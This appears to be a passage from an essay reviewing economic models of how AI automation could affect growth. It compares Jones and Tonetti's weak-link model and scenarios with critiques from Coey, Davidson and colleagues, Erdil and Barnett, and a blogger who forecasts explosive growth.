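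In a set of slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that making 17 of a chain's 20 links infinitely strong can have only modest effects. The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. If the perfected tasks account for a share s of total costs, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). For 17 of 20 equally costly tasks, s is 0.85. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and output rises by a factor of 1/0.15, or 6.7.

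| Tasks that machines do perfectly | Output at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything software now does (2% of GDP) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all work, by pay (one third of GDP) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 17 tasks out of 20 | 2.3 times | 6.7 times | 296 times |
| 19 tasks out of 20 | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The second row is Jones and Tonetti's stand-in for all the work a person can do on a computer. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, an unlimited free supply of that work would make the economy only about a fifth larger. These are immediate effects, before any new inventions, but they show why an economist who uses weak-link models expects only modest gains from a data centre full of geniuses.

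They base the elasticity on estimates of how easily machines replace labour. One review puts the average at 0.3, and more recent studies find 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits because the estimates include companies' freedom to switch a task from people to machines.

They also cite the history of computing. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing had been a good substitute for everything else, companies would have spent a growing share on it as it got cheaper. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) asks what someone in 1970 would have predicted on learning that computing power would become 100 million times cheaper. Few would have guessed that the American economy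 would keep growing at 2% a year.

Computers are an imperfect guide to AI, though. Jones writes that a computer can invert a matrix at lightning speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test. AI systems working as researchers would take over jobs such as deciding which hypothesis to test. That would remove a weak link that cheaper computing did not, but the weak links that need hands and equipment would remain.

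### Two scenarios

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti estimated how quickly machines have taken over tasks in the past. They had a ChatGPT research tool list the essential tasks in several industries and judge how far companies had automated each task in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over 1.7% of the tasks people still did.

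Most growth came from this spread of machines to new tasks. Making machines better at tasks they already do well soon stops helping. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the old ones, the United States would have lost at least 87% of its total factor productivity (TFP) growth up to 2023.

The economists estimate that machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs, but this estimate depends heavily on the rate of automation that ChatGPT reported. If the true rate were half that, the minimum would drop to 0.1 points. The economists label the paper preliminary and warn that its numbers may change.

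In both of their scenarios, automation raises output, higher output pays for more research, and research leads to more automation. In the first, machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business as a whole, and growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, a sign that the equations no longer apply, but growth would be explosive well before that.

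If people always have to do some of the tasks, growth does not explode in either scenario. It eventually slows to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which the economists assume people get better at their work. But they find that for decades before that, the economy grows almost as it would if machines were going to end up doing everything, so we cannot tell from today's growth figures which path it is on.

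Even the fast scenario is much slower than a century's progress in a decade. Income in 2050 is 7.4 times what the old trend would have produced, which puts the economy roughly a hundred years ahead of that trend after about thirty years. The scenario also assumes initial growth of about twice the actual American rate. However, the fast scenario reaches 13% growth in Jones's slides from May 2026, up from just under 10% in the March draft.

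Rising difficulty explains almost none of the gap between the two forecasts. Jones and Tonetti use a β of 3 and no duplication penalty (λ = 1), while MacAskill and Moorhouse use a β of 2.4 and a λ of 0.75. With Jones and Tonetti's values, the conservative projection would give about 310 years of progress instead of 280. The change in β has no effect on this result, because β cancels out whenever progress is counted in years of the default path. With an elasticity of 0.3 between thinking and physical inputs, the same projection would give at most 14 years unless physical inputs grew faster than usual. This is only an illustration, since Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 describes tasks across the whole economy rather than research, but no plausible change to β or λ would make nearly as much difference.

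The other large difference is that MacAskill and Moorhouse give research its own supply of thinking, which grows ten-million-fold in a decade, while in the economists' model companies pay for research out of ordinary output and automate it at the same pace as everything else. Research in that model therefore cannot get far ahead of the rest of the economy.

### How fast machines could take over the last tasks

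If the set of tasks that people still do shrank by a steady 1.7% a year, it would halve in about 41 years. At 4% a year, close to the rate in the computer industry, it would halve in about 17. The sharpest criticism of Jones and Tonetti is that neither rate applies any more.

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor expects AI to outdo people by about 2030 at all the remaining tasks that growth depends on. The blogger argues that AI systems crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when what they learned on one task began to help with others, and that Jones and Tonetti could not have seen this effect because their data end between 2017 and 2023. On this view, robots now need more computing power, data and ordinary hardware engineering, but no new insight. Once people are no longer the weak links, the argument goes, the low elasticity hardly matters. The blogger expects growth to reach at least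 30% a year by 2040, and to face limits such as energy supply after that.

Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will do for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and calming a patient with dementia at night. The slow spread of driverless cars supports their caution. Jones points out that more than twenty years have passed since DARPA, a US military research agency, held its 2005 race for them. People still do most of the driving, although it is a single task with huge rewards for automating it.

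Mathematicians and forecasters were badly wrong about how soon AI would prove famous theorems, which is a reason to distrust confident claims that a task is decades from automation. Their error is weaker evidence about wiring and nursing, where a computer cannot check millions of practice attempts. A date of 2030 also conflates inventing a capable robot with building enough of them. A robot that can rewire a house might exist by then, but companies would still have to build tens of millions before the shortage of electricians stopped being a constraint.

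Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the structure of Jones and Tonetti's model rather than its dates. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task. Coey argues that companies would in practice aim their research at the bottlenecks, because that is most profitable. Jones writes in his slides that weak links earn high returns, which strengthens the point. But companies have had the same incentive since 1950, and the 1.7% a year already includes their response to it. For Coey's objection to change the forecast, AI would have to make research on bottlenecks more productive, not just more attractive.

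Coey's other main suggestion is to count AI systems as workers that companies can build, much as they build machines. Human labour slows growth in the model because it improves and multiplies slowly, while digital workers can do both faster. That seems right for tasks done on a computer, and it would leave fewer weak links, nearly all physical. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

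### When progress in one field speeds up another

Jones and Tonetti treat software as one product among many, so unlimited software adds at most 2% to GDP. But software is also a tool for research in other fields. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model such connections as an "innovation network", in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive.

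Two fields can accelerate together even if neither could alone, when progress in each also improves the other. Suppose a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.6% improvement in software and a 0.5% improvement in chips, and a 1% improvement in chips leads to a further 0.6% improvement in chips and a 0.5% improvement in software. Neither field could sustain acceleration by itself, since each round of improvement would be only 0.6 times the size of the last. Together, a 1% improvement in both leads to a 1.1% improvement in both, and then to 1.21%.

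The full model adds a second loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produced infinite growth within six years.

The six years start only once AI does all software research. The economists also report that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti disagree with their critics about how fast it will advance. If machines take over the remaining tasks quickly, no weak link lasts long enough to stop the loops. But if a few tasks can't be automated for twenty years, they could hold back chip factories and laboratories for most of that time, however good the software becomes.

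### Automating research or automating everything else

Erdil and Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, also expect explosive growth, perhaps ten times as fast as today or more, but they think most of it will come from outside research. They start from official US estimates that research funded by private companies added about 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth between 1988 and 2022. Including public research brings the total to about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the growth in output per hour. Much of the rest came from more equipment, better management and practice on the job. Companies also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. An AI that could do any job would therefore be worth far more doing other work than doing research.

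Those estimates probably understate the value of research, because inventions often benefit people who did not pay for them. Erdil and Barnett reply that even if research explained all TFP growth, as Bloom and his co-authors assume, 1% more research would raise output by only about 0.3%, compared with 0.6% for 1% more labour. That is a reasonable answer about AI's value to the economy, but it is less relevant to when a distant technology arrives, since an invention can come decades early without adding much to GDP.

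Their second argument is that AI will take over most ordinary jobs before it can do a researcher's whole job. They judged that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform, and for only one of the five most important, which include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. Mathematics has not followed the predicted order, because AI was proving famous theorems while people still did most ordinary work. Their prediction remains plausible for laboratory science, since a machine that can prepare tissue samples could probably do many other manual tasks.

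Erdil and Barnett expect AI to speed up science mainly by automating the work around it, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need. The research equation is consistent with this view if thinking is a poor substitute for equipment. At an elasticity of substitution of one half, unlimited thinking raises a decade's progress from 10 years' worth to 21. If laboratories and equipment doubled every year as well, it would rise to 109.
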